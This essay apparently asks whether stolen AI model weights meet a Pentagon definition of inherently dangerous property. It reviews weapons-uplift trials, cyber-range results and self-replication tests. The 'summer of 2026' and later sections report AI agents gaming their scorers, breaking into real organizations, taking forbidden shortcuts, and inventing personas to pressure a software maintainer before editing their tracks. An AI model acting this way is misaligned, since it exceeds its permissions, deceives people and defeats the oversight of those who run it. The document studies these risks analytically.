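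In Zhang's study, the models alone often outscored the novices using them. The novices evidently did not get everything they could from the models, and a thief who learned to use them well would get more.

Almost 90 percent of participants also had little trouble getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. A thief with the weights would have had little advantage over an ordinary customer for that kind of question. Stealing a 2026 model might give a thief more of an advantage, because companies now restrict biology more tightly. In June, Anthropic publicly released Mythos 5's underlying model as Fable 5, with new classifiers that send many biology questions to a less capable model.

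Test scores are also becoming less useful as a measure of danger. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many standard tasks are no longer informative. Recent gains were mainly in difficult tasks, which researchers think matter most for real-world risk.

### Amazon's test of attack plans

Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons have received less study. The largest comparison covers all three along with biology, and comes from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked people with a little relevant education to plan attacks, some with the help of an unreleased frontier model. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

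They set their criteria in advance. Participants in the first three fields needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject, while the nuclear field had only an upper limit. Chemical, biological and radiological plans had to aim for at least 100 casualties. The nuclear scenario involved smuggling material, so it had no casualty target. The researchers then divided participants into three groups:

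- Group A planned with only the internet on the first day, and revised the plan with the model on the second.
- Group B planned with only the internet, for one day.
- Group C planned with the model from the start, for one day.

Comparing Group C's plans with the other groups' first-day plans shows whether the model helps people write a plan, and comparing Group A's two versions shows whether it helps them improve one. Experts who didn't know which plans had involved the model graded each stage for accuracy, completeness and chances of success. The researchers called uplift "material" only if the same measure improved in both comparisons, by at least a tenth of its scale and by more than chance would explain.

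| Field | Participants in groups A, B and C | Material uplift | Experts' estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Experts' estimated chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45, 47, 45 | No | 11% | 11% |
| Biological | 45, 45, 49 | No | 7% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | 43, 42, 35 | Yes | 23% | 21% |
| Nuclear | 45, 44, 46 | No | 8% | Not assessed |

The two right-hand columns cover plans written with the model, and give the lowest of the expert panels' average estimates. (The groups add up to 531, although Gupta and colleagues give the total as 527.)

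The radiological finding deserves some weight because the test was strict. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and the model made a measurable difference to people's plans for one. No group spent a second day revising its plan without the model, so some of Group A's improvement may be due to the extra day. But the radiological result also had to hold in the comparison with Group C, where everyone had one day.

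A strict test can also miss smaller effects, so a finding of "no material uplift" in biology does not rule out a smaller uplift. Good instruction did not always produce better plans. Experts rated the model's instruction as good as a specialist's in 19 to 69 percent of cases, depending on the field, but only one field showed material uplift.

Amazon then trained the model further to resist misuse and updated its content filters. When the researchers tested it again, it no longer exceeded their thresholds. The second result is reassuring about the product, but the first is a better guide to the capabilities someone would get by stealing the weights.

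Nobody carried out any of these plans, so the percentages are experts' guesses about whether a plan would work. Someone with a good radiological plan would still have to get the radioactive material.

### Anthropic's tests of 2026 models

Most of the published human trials with 2026 models come from Anthropic's reports on its own releases. Participants usually had a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. That version is the closest published substitute for what a thief would have, although it still occasionally refused or gave weaker answers than it could have.

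| Model and date | Task | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Write a complete protocol for recovering a virus | 12 PhD-level biologists with the model, 6 with only the internet | The model group did significantly better, but averaged 4.3 fatal errors |
| Mythos Preview, April | Plan a catastrophic biological attack | 10 PhD-level biologists, all with the model | Graders found no plan that was both heavily improved by the model and likely to succeed |
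| Mythos 5, June | Plan a catastrophic biological attack | 5 teams of a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user | Teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps |
| Mythos 5, June | Plan an attack with a new chemical agent | 7 PhD chemists with the model, 3 with only the internet | The model gave significant uplift, but plans left physical and scaling problems unsolved |
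| Mythos 5, June | Protect a crop from an engineered disease | 6 PhD-level biologists, each with an AI expert | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
| Mythos 5.1, September | The same crop problem | 5 PhD-level biologists, each with an AI expert | Specialists finished slightly ahead, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart |

In the virus trial, Anthropic listed 18 possible errors, each of which would make the procedure fail. People using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 of these errors, more than those using Mythos Preview. Making fewer errors didn't bring people proportionally closer to a virus, because even one ruins the work unless someone notices and fixes it. A group using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged only 5.6, possibly because it had an extra day, and differences between groups of about ten people can easily be due to chance.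 Anthropic also warned that even experts would find a perfect protocol difficult to carry out.

The crop exercise is the strongest sign that a model can replace scarce expertise. Graders thought the June teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but the teams finished them in 16 hours. The two rounds suggest that the model removed much of the specialists' advantage in writing a research plan, but they involved only eleven teams, and no team had to grow a plant or make anything.

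Anthropic also asked experts to develop attack scenarios with each model and rate its help from 0 to 4. Anthropic reports that in September, biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. One chemist gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of the company's models a 4, the score for help comparable to a world-leading expert's. The models also made confident mistakes, including quantities that turned out to be guesses. People who knew enough to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans. A thief who is new to the field would therefore probably get less from the same weights than an expert would.

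Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons. It was more worried about how Mythos 5, a more capable model, could help skilled people. It concluded that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could likely speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It still decided that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, the threshold for replacing a world-leading specialist, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

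Anthropic also thought that a determined and very sophisticated state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not think that such states were prioritizing this, or that the risk of their gaining access was higher than for other models on the market. The company designed the tests, wrote the threshold and made the final decision, so this is an informed opinion from an interested party. But it had little to gain by admitting that a state might steal its model.

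### The experiments nobody has published

As of December 2026, no randomized laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Such trials are so slow that the models they test are no longer at the frontier when the results come out. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR thinks researchers could do the next one faster, and that cost is less of an obstacle than people assume.

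There also seems to be no large laboratory trial with skilled biologists, whom Anthropic thinks its best models help most. The laboratory evidence comes from novices using old models, while the evidence on newer models comes mainly from skilled people writing plans. Nobody can simply combine the two to estimate what a trained team could build with a 2026 model.

None of these studies compares a frontier model with the best open-weight model, which a thief could download instead. Hong, Zhang and Gupta used the internet without AI as the baseline, and Anthropic's April report used the tools available in 2023. These comparisons show how much AI helps, but the case for guarding a particular set of weights depends on how much risk their theft would add to that from open-weight models. A trial that gave one group of biologists the frontier model and another the best open-weight model would give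 a much better idea of that added risk.

### From stolen weights to deaths

A successful biological attack would easily meet the harm part of the Pentagon's test. The main doubt is whether possessing the weights "would create" the threat, because the studies mainly cover the knowledge and planning an attack requires and a little of the laboratory work.

Hardly anyone has tried to quantify how uplift translates into harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a future version of Active Site's trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Fivefold is nearly twice the top of the range that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task. The forecast is only a judgment, but it suggests that a lack of laboratory skill is just one of several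 things that keep people from causing outbreaks.

Último Segundo reported that Anthropic had stopped several scientists this year from using its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons. Some of the requests appear to have come from state laboratories, according to Enikos (2026), a Greek news site summarizing a *New York Times* analysis. In the same article, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, calls the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk "relatively limited" but thinks this could change as models designed for biological research improve. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own.

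The evidence does not show that stolen weights would make a lone novice a threat to life. In the only large laboratory trial, nearly all the novices failed even though they were given a laboratory. A better model would probably help more novices succeed, but a novice working alone would still need the materials and a laboratory.

The case is stronger for a hostile team that already has trained biologists and a laboratory. Anthropic's findings suggest that Mythos 5's weights would improve such a team's chances, perhaps considerably. But the team may already be dangerous, in which case the weights would mainly add to an existing threat. A model that crossed CB-2 would come closer to meeting the definition, because it could substitute for the one expert the team couldn't recruit.

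States are the most likely to succeed at stealing model weights, but no published study has measured how much a model would help their own specialists.

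## Cyber attack and autonomous action

Cyber attack is easier to test than biological attack because researchers can build a network of computers and tell a model to break in. The model carries out every step itself, and nobody is in danger. Such tests have also produced evidence about autonomy, because some models went on to attack real systems without being told to.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

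The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In one of them, "The Last Ones", the model must carry out a 32-step attack on a small company, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

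AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. In the test, the model started with access to the network, which nobody was defending, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI didn't claim that the model could break into a well-defended company.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. It has much stronger security, and AISI didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had beaten it.

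| Range | What it simulates | Model and month of report | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Same | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Same | GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A network that controls industrial equipment | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May | 3 of 10 |
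| Zero Energy | A company network with strong security | GPT-5.6 Sol, December | None |
| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6 Astra, December | 11 of 11 that ran to the end |
| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 12 of 12 |

A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 43 hours and $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, tested them and built their own tools, behavior AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges.

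The range was still easier to attack than a real company in some ways. It had automatic protection but no security staff to notice the intruder and respond, and AISI had to switch off some Windows protections for technical reasons. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though they had no login credentials. But the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defense agency, thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. He added that the result didn't prove they could reliably break into any hardened organization.

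AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result is close to what a thief could achieve with the stolen weights. The thief could also guide the model or give it more computing time, and AISI treats its result as a minimum.

Tests on real software have had more mixed results. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, gave Astra real programs and devices to attack, with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, including some in widely used software. However, it failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of those in the top category.

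The pace is also hard to measure. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the longest cyber tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. But the long-task estimate relies on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could not measure the upper limit of its ability.

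### Whether cyber attacks kill people

A model could score perfectly on all these tests without meeting the Pentagon's definition of inherently dangerous property, which requires a threat of death or serious injury. The victims of most cyber attacks lose money, time or privacy. In late November 2026, for example, someone attacked the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, although the government hadn't finished investigating. Several online services went down, but the department kept paying pensions and benefits as normal.

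Attacks on hospitals are more dangerous. In June 2024, criminals used ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, to attack Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result.

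An earlier German case shows how hard it is to prove that a cyber attack caused a death. In September 2020 ransomware forced Düsseldorf's university hospital to turn away emergency patients, and an ambulance had to take a seriously ill woman to another city. She died, and prosecutors considered a charge of negligent homicide. They decided they couldn't show the delay had killed her, because she might well have died anyway.

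Because individual cases are so ambiguous, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023) looked for extra deaths in the records of Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers older Americans. *Hacked to Pieces?* estimates that ransomware attacks on hospitals killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Roughly 3 in 100 hospitalized Medicare patients die in the hospital in normal times, compared with about 4 in 100 of those already there when an attack begins, although nobody could tell which of these deaths the attack caused.

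These estimates assume that nothing else worsened patient outcomes at the attacked hospitals during those weeks, and they exclude everyone without Medicare. Still, they are good evidence that cyber attacks threaten lives as well as money and data. They also suggest that the death toll so far is small, given how common ransomware attacks on hospitals have become.

An attack on industrial equipment could kill more directly. In 2017 hackers got into the safety system of a Saudi refinery, which was designed to shut the plant down before an explosion or toxic gas leak. They caused two emergency shutdowns, apparently by accident, and nobody was hurt. In 2022 the US Department of Justice charged a Russian government researcher over the attack. Mythos Preview succeeded on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated plant, but nobody was defending it. A real plant also has valves, alarms and human operators that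 can prevent a computer failure from becoming a disaster.

### Who would use a stolen model, and for what

The danger from a stolen model's cyber abilities depends largely on who steals it. Criminal gangs mostly want money. The Düsseldorf attackers had apparently meant to hit the university, and they handed over the decryption key when police told them they had hit its hospital. But many other gangs have attacked hospitals on purpose, and these attacks can kill patients even when the attackers don't intend to.

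A hostile state may be more capable than other attackers but wait longer to do damage. In 2024 US agencies said that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had gained access to American energy, water and transport networks so that they could disrupt those services in a crisis. A better model might help the hackers get into more of these networks, but whether anybody died would depend mainly on whether there was a war.

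In the cyber case, the hardest part of the Pentagon's definition to meet is "would create". Gangs could attack hospitals long before AI models were good at hacking, so a stolen model would often add to an existing threat rather than create one. According to IBTimes UK, the NCSC found that AI-assisted attacks, which have increased since September 2026, exploited old weaknesses and gave attackers no new abilities. The agency found that they differed from ordinary attacks mainly in speed, persistence and cost.

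Astra may be different, since most criminals cannot find unknown flaws and take over a well-secured network. A gang that stole its weights might be able to attack hospitals that had previously kept the gang out. That would come much closer to creating a threat, but nobody has published a test of whether amateurs or ordinary criminals can do significantly more damage with such a model. AISI tested the models acting alone and did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

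### Defenders have the models too

Unlike a rocket launcher, a model can help protect the same target it could be used to attack, because it can find a software flaw for the owner as well as for a thief. Defenders told AISI that recent models had produced significant advances in finding vulnerabilities. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, after many of them had complained that leading models refused legitimate requests.

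Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that such refusals by American frontier models hindered the AI company Hugging Face in July, when it was trying to analyze an attack on its own systems. The company used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. A thief with unprotected weights would not have faced those refusals.

Defenders can keep using a model after a thief has copied it. A theft would therefore probably do the most damage just before or after a new model is finished, when the thief could exploit flaws that few defenders have had a chance to find. The same theft should do less damage if a company has already spent six months using the model to fix important software.

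After someone finds a flaw, someone has to write a repair and every user has to install it, which can take months at a hospital with old equipment. Haigh now advises organizations to patch vulnerabilities within hours. This advice is sensible but hard for many organizations to follow, so attackers have an advantage even when both sides have the same model.

### Whether a model can copy itself

Everything so far assumes that a person stole the model and gave it a target. A model that could copy itself to other computers and keep running there might not need a thief. Researchers call this self-replication, and AISI has tested the separate abilities it would require. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025) divided them into four groups in *RepliBench*:

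- obtaining money and computing power;
- getting hold of the model's own weights;
- setting up a working copy on another computer;
- keeping that copy running for a long time.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model Black and colleagues tested, scored at least 50% on 15 of 20 kinds of task, where a task counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. Models could rent computers and copy weights that had only simple protection, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running for long. The researchers concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

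AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that leading models' success rate on tests of self-replication rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. AISI cautioned that these were simplified tasks in controlled settings, and that doing well on them didn't mean a model could replicate itself in the real world. A model would need expensive hardware and would have to succeed at every stage to escape, and the owner of a computer it took over might notice and shut it down.

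These figures are from 2025, and AISI doesn't appear to have published comparable ones for 2026 models. A model that can take over a network like Zero Energy would probably do better at the stages that require getting past security, but that ability is weaker evidence that it could pay for hardware or stay hidden.

A model can also have an ability without using it unprompted. In December 2025 AISI reported that none of the models it tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behavior, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, but this was no longer true by July 2026.

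### The summer of 2026

In the largest incident, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of AI agents, models that can use software tools and work through a task without supervision. From July 11 to 13, these agents attacked Hugging Face, whose website hosts models and data for AI developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before anyone had publicly identified the attacker. On July 20, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

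METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the program that scored them worked, while early press reports said they were trying to steal the answers to their test. Either way, they seem to have broken into a company to get a better score. No published account appears to describe anyone being physically hurt.

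Anthropic then searched its own records. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations since April, and it later added a fourth incident. In one case a harmful software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In all four, someone had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the real internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests. Anthropic later scanned its records again, had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts, and found no further cases as serious. (Relying on Claude to look for Claude's misconduct has an obvious weakness.)

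The third case is the best documented. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test that the institute ran 122 times in July on seven models, with internet access deliberately turned on and safeguards turned off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

Most of the actions came from a single Mythos 5 agent's long effort to get harmful code into a public software project. The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm, although it said several attempts had come close to succeeding.

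Several facts limit what we can conclude from these incidents. The developers or testers had told the agents to attack something and had removed safeguards. The agents in Anthropic's tests had false information about where they were, and AISI couldn't tell whether its own agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Errors in some of AISI's instructions also made the task seem impossible without breaking the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to succeed without doing so.

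Models seem to break rules often in hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found all five models in an earlier study taking prohibited shortcuts, in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of test runs. More capable models didn't clearly do this more often, and AISI thought training methods were a major reason for the differences.

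In September AISI used a complete simulation, where GPT-6 Astra couldn't reach anyone real, to test whether it would repeat Mythos 5's behavior. Astra carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software other people rely on) in 29.2 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and the targets were outside the assigned task.

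In OpenAI's own simulation of 54,218 tasks, however, reviewers flagged serious misconduct by Astra 34 times, compared with 73 times for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results could be right, because a model may behave well on ordinary work and badly on a difficult hacking task with its safeguards off. A thief who wanted a hacking tool would use the model for hacking tasks with its safeguards off.

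This matters for inherently dangerous property because a thief might lose control of what he stole. Someone who took a model only to steal money could give it a difficult target and find that it had attacked a hospital's software supplier along the way. The weights would then resemble a vial of virus, which can hurt people even if the thief doesn't intend it to. In the incidents so far, however, the models damaged or threatened computer systems and targeted people with deception, without injuring them.

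### When the model is the thief

If a model copied its own weights to a rented server without permission, its owner would lose control of the weights and something unauthorized would be running them, even if no human had stolen them.

The Pentagon defines inherently dangerous property by what it would do in the hands of an "unauthorized individual". US courts have usually taken "individual" to mean a human being. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court relied on that meaning when it held that an AI system can't be an inventor under patent law. A military lawyer would probably read the directive the same way, so a model couldn't be the unauthorized holder of its own weights.

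A commander can still classify the weights as inherently dangerous property, since he can ask what a human thief would do with them. But the classification would be little use against an escape, because deadly force is force against people, and a guard who sees a model copying itself has nobody to shoot. He could unplug the network cable or cut the power, but the rules on deadly force already allow that. In practice he wouldn't notice the copying, because it would look like any other traffic leaving the building.

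A guard might have someone to stop if the model persuaded a person to help. AISI's agent tried to manipulate a stranger into accepting its code, and a more capable one might send a technician a convincing email asking him to collect a drive and take it to another office. The technician would think he was doing his job. The directive treats theft as a good enough sign of danger, which would be wrong here. The technician might not even be committing theft, which normally requires an intention to steal, but a guard would see a man leaving with a drive he had no permission to take.

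A model can also do damage without its weights being copied elsewhere. No public account of the July incidents describes a model copying its weights to an outside computer. The agents worked from computers that their developers or testers controlled and reached outside systems over the internet. OpenAI now plans for two routes to serious cyber harm, malicious use by people and unauthorized action by the model itself. Armed protection of the weights addresses part of the first route and none of the second. After its own incident, AISI tightened its control over internet access and began building monitoring that can block an agent while it is working.

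Even the first route doesn't always involve theft. According to SC Media, a few people got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in 2026 through another company's systems, partly by guessing the model's web address. They could use the model but apparently never had its weights, so physical security at the servers would not have detected them.

### Compared with biological weapons

The evidence that models have dangerous capabilities is much stronger for cyber attack than for biology. Astra took over a well-secured simulated network without help every time it finished the test, and other models have broken into real organizations. In biology, nearly everyone in the only large laboratory trial failed, and the people who wrote attack plans with newer models never had to carry them out.

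The harm from a cyber attack is less certain than the harm from releasing a pathogen. A contagious pathogen can spread without further work by the attacker, while ransomware kills only if it delays someone's care at a critical moment. A hospital can also go back to paper records, send patients elsewhere and restore its files from backups. Killing thousands of people through a cyber attack would probably require disabling power or water over a large area for weeks, or causing disasters at several industrial plants, and no known attack has come close to either.

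However, criminals launch cyber attacks on hospitals and companies every day, whereas very few people have ever tried to start an epidemic. If thieves sold a model like Astra to ransomware gangs, someone would almost certainly use it for crime within weeks, and some of the victims might be hospitals. One victim is enough for the Pentagon's test, so in this respect a stolen hacking tool that occasionally causes a patient's death fits the test better than a biology assistant that might someday help cause a pandemic. It would be odd if guards could shoot to protect the hacking tool but not the biology assistant, since most people who worry about AI are far more afraid of a pandemic.

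## How certain the danger would have to be

A stolen hacking tool might kill a few hospital patients, while there is a much smaller chance that a stolen biology assistant would help someone cause a pandemic. Which one deserves stronger protection depends on how much proof is needed to justify a protective measure, and on whether the size of a harm can make up for its lower probability.

### Three standards of proof

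| Standard | What the evidence has to show | Rough probability | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger cannot be ruled out | Tests have not shown that the danger is absent | Could be very small | AI developers, when they add safeguards |
| Danger is more likely than not | The evidence for danger outweighs the evidence against it | Above 50 percent | American civil courts, in most lawsuits |
| Danger is ready to happen | Little besides the theft has to occur before someone is at risk | No stated figure, but high | The Pentagon, for deadly force |

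AI developers often act merely because they can't rule out danger, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did at first with Astra. Whether a model meets this standard depends as much on what its testers know as on the model itself. A company that has run no tests can't rule anything out, so its model would meet the standard even if it were harmless. Such a mistake does little harm if it only leads to more encryption.

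The deadly-force rule requires something close to certainty, since the Department of Defense defines "imminent" as a level of certainty that something is ready to happen. A danger that testers merely could not rule out would not qualify.

The standards also differ in what has to be proved. Developers' thresholds mostly concern a model's abilities, whereas the directive and Anthropic's draft bill concern death and injury. (The bill's "foreseeable, near-term risk" probably falls somewhere between the extremes.) It can therefore be more likely than not that a model has a dangerous ability, even though the most anyone can say about deaths is that they can't be ruled out.

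### Weighing the risk against the cost

One way to decide how much proof is enough is to compare the expected harm with the cost of preventing it. On this rule, a measure is justified when:

probability of harm × size of harm > cost of the measure

American lawyers know a version of this as the Hand formula, after Judge Learned Hand, who used it in a 1947 case about an unattended barge that broke loose. Dividing the cost of a precaution by the size of the harm gives the lowest probability that justifies the precaution. If a disaster would cost $10 billion, a $1 million precaution makes sense at any probability above 0.01 percent, but a $1 billion precaution needs a probability above 10 percent. These thresholds apply if the precaution would prevent the disaster entirely, and they double if it would stop only half of such disasters.

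A duty to secure weights needs less proof of danger than the use of lethal force does. The duty costs money and slows down some engineers, but a company can drop a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary. Lethal force kills someone, sometimes a person who wasn't stealing anything, and nobody can reverse that. The Department of Defense applies a similar scale in its own rules, which let guards use non-deadly force to stop someone from destroying any of the department's property, dangerous or not.

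The formula produces this ordering only if it assigns a very high cost to killing someone. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $14 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth paying for. By that measure, a $100 million security program costs as much as about seven lives, so shooting one thief would cost far less than the program. Hardly anyone would accept this, because most people think deliberately killing a person is much worse than failing to spend money that might have saved one. The law also treats deliberate killing as much worse, but the formula doesn't include this difference unless someone adds it.

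### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a man steals weights that could help with a biological attack. There is a 5 percent chance that he will attempt one. He would have a 1 percent chance of succeeding without the model and a 2 percent chance with it, and success would kill 10,000 people. None of these numbers comes from a study. They only show how the calculation works:

- Expected deaths without the model: 5% × 1% × 10,000 = 5
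- Expected deaths with the model: 5% × 2% × 10,000 = 10
- Expected deaths that the theft adds: 10 − 5 = 5

Now suppose that another man steals a rocket launcher, and that there is a 50 percent chance he will kill five people with it.

| | Stolen weights | Stolen rocket launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance that anyone dies | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | 50% (1 in 2) |
| Deaths if it happens | 10,000 | 5 |
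| Added expected deaths | 5 | 2.5 |

The weights are twice as dangerous as the rocket launcher, measured in expected deaths. But their theft adds only a 0.05 percent chance of catastrophe, which no ordinary reader would call imminent.

If guards shot every thief in both situations, they would kill, on average, two rocket thieves for each attack they prevented and 2,000 weight thieves for each catastrophe. Under the expected-harm rule, those 2,000 deaths are a good trade because they would save 10,000 people, but 1,999 of the people killed would never have caused the catastrophe.

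The law treats the theft of dangerous property as a good enough sign of bad intent, so it may be fairer to assume the thief is certain to attempt an attack. The expected deaths added by the model then rise from 5 to 100, but the model still adds only one percentage point to his chance of success. To match the rocket launcher's 50 percent, the model would have to raise his chance from 1 percent to 51 percent, and no published uplift trial suggests an increase near that size for a complete biological attack.

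The result also depends heavily on the 5 percent chance of an attempt, which nobody knows how to measure. At 2.5 percent, the weights and the rocket launcher are equally dangerous. At half a percent, stealing the weights adds half an expected death. But a man with a helpful model might be more willing to try. If so, the illustration understates the danger, because it uses the same 5 percent with and without the model.

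### Whether a larger harm should need less certainty

People who think the size of the harm should count can object that, if it is ignored, guards could shoot to protect a box of ammunition that might kill one person, but not a file that might, with a low probability, kill millions. US law has sometimes accepted less certainty when the possible harm was greater, as in Judge Warren's ruling in the *Progressive* case. The Energy Department's guards may also shoot to protect an amount of plutonium too small to make a bomb. A country can learn from experience how often stolen rifles kill people, but it would be too dangerous to learn in the same way how often stolen models cause pandemics.

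The main objection is that very small probabilities are guesses. A trial with a few hundred people can distinguish a 20 percent success rate from a 40 percent one, but no trial could distinguish a 0.05 percent chance of catastrophe from a 0.005 percent chance. Yet that difference would reduce the expected toll in the illustration from 5 deaths to half a death. If a large enough death toll can make up for any amount of doubt, someone who wants to justify a shooting can do so by raising the estimated toll. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens to kill an absurdly large number of people unless you hand over your wallet. Under the expected-harm rule, you should hand it over, however unlikely it is that he could carry out the threat.

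Supporters of counting the size of the harm reasonably answer that ignoring a small probability amounts to treating it as zero. Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown without a long record of meltdowns. They use records of past failures to estimate how often each pump and valve fails, work out which combinations of failures would be disastrous, and publish their assumptions so that others can check them. Analysts could try the same approach for stolen weights, but they have no similar record of how often people who steal AI models decide to start an epidemic.

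The best reply from those who want certainty is that a huge but unlikely harm is a reason to use milder measures first. Against a 1-in-2,000 chance of catastrophe, a government could require encryption, staff vetting and limits on how fast anyone can copy data. Some of these measures also stop theft over the network, which armed guards cannot prevent. Lethal force adds protection only when someone is physically carrying the weights away and nothing milder would stop them, so its benefit is limited to the risk that remains after all the other precautions, which may be very small.

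This reply seems right. The size of the harm justifies expensive security on weak evidence, but it does much less to justify shooting someone. The Department of Defense directive takes a similar approach to vehicles. Guards may fire at a driver who poses an imminent danger only if the benefit to public safety reasonably appears to outweigh other risks, such as a crash or a ricochet. They weigh these harms only after finding an imminent danger, so the expected benefit can't justify a shot without one.

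### How open-weight models shrink the danger of a theft

In the illustration, the thief's 1 percent chance of success without the stolen model depended on what else he could use. If he can download an equally good open-weight model, his chance is 2 percent whether or not he steals one. The total danger hasn't fallen, since everyone who wants such a model's help can now get it. But the theft no longer adds to that danger, so shooting the thief would protect nobody.

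How much danger a theft adds therefore depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index of overall ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of around three months, according to its *Open-weight models*.

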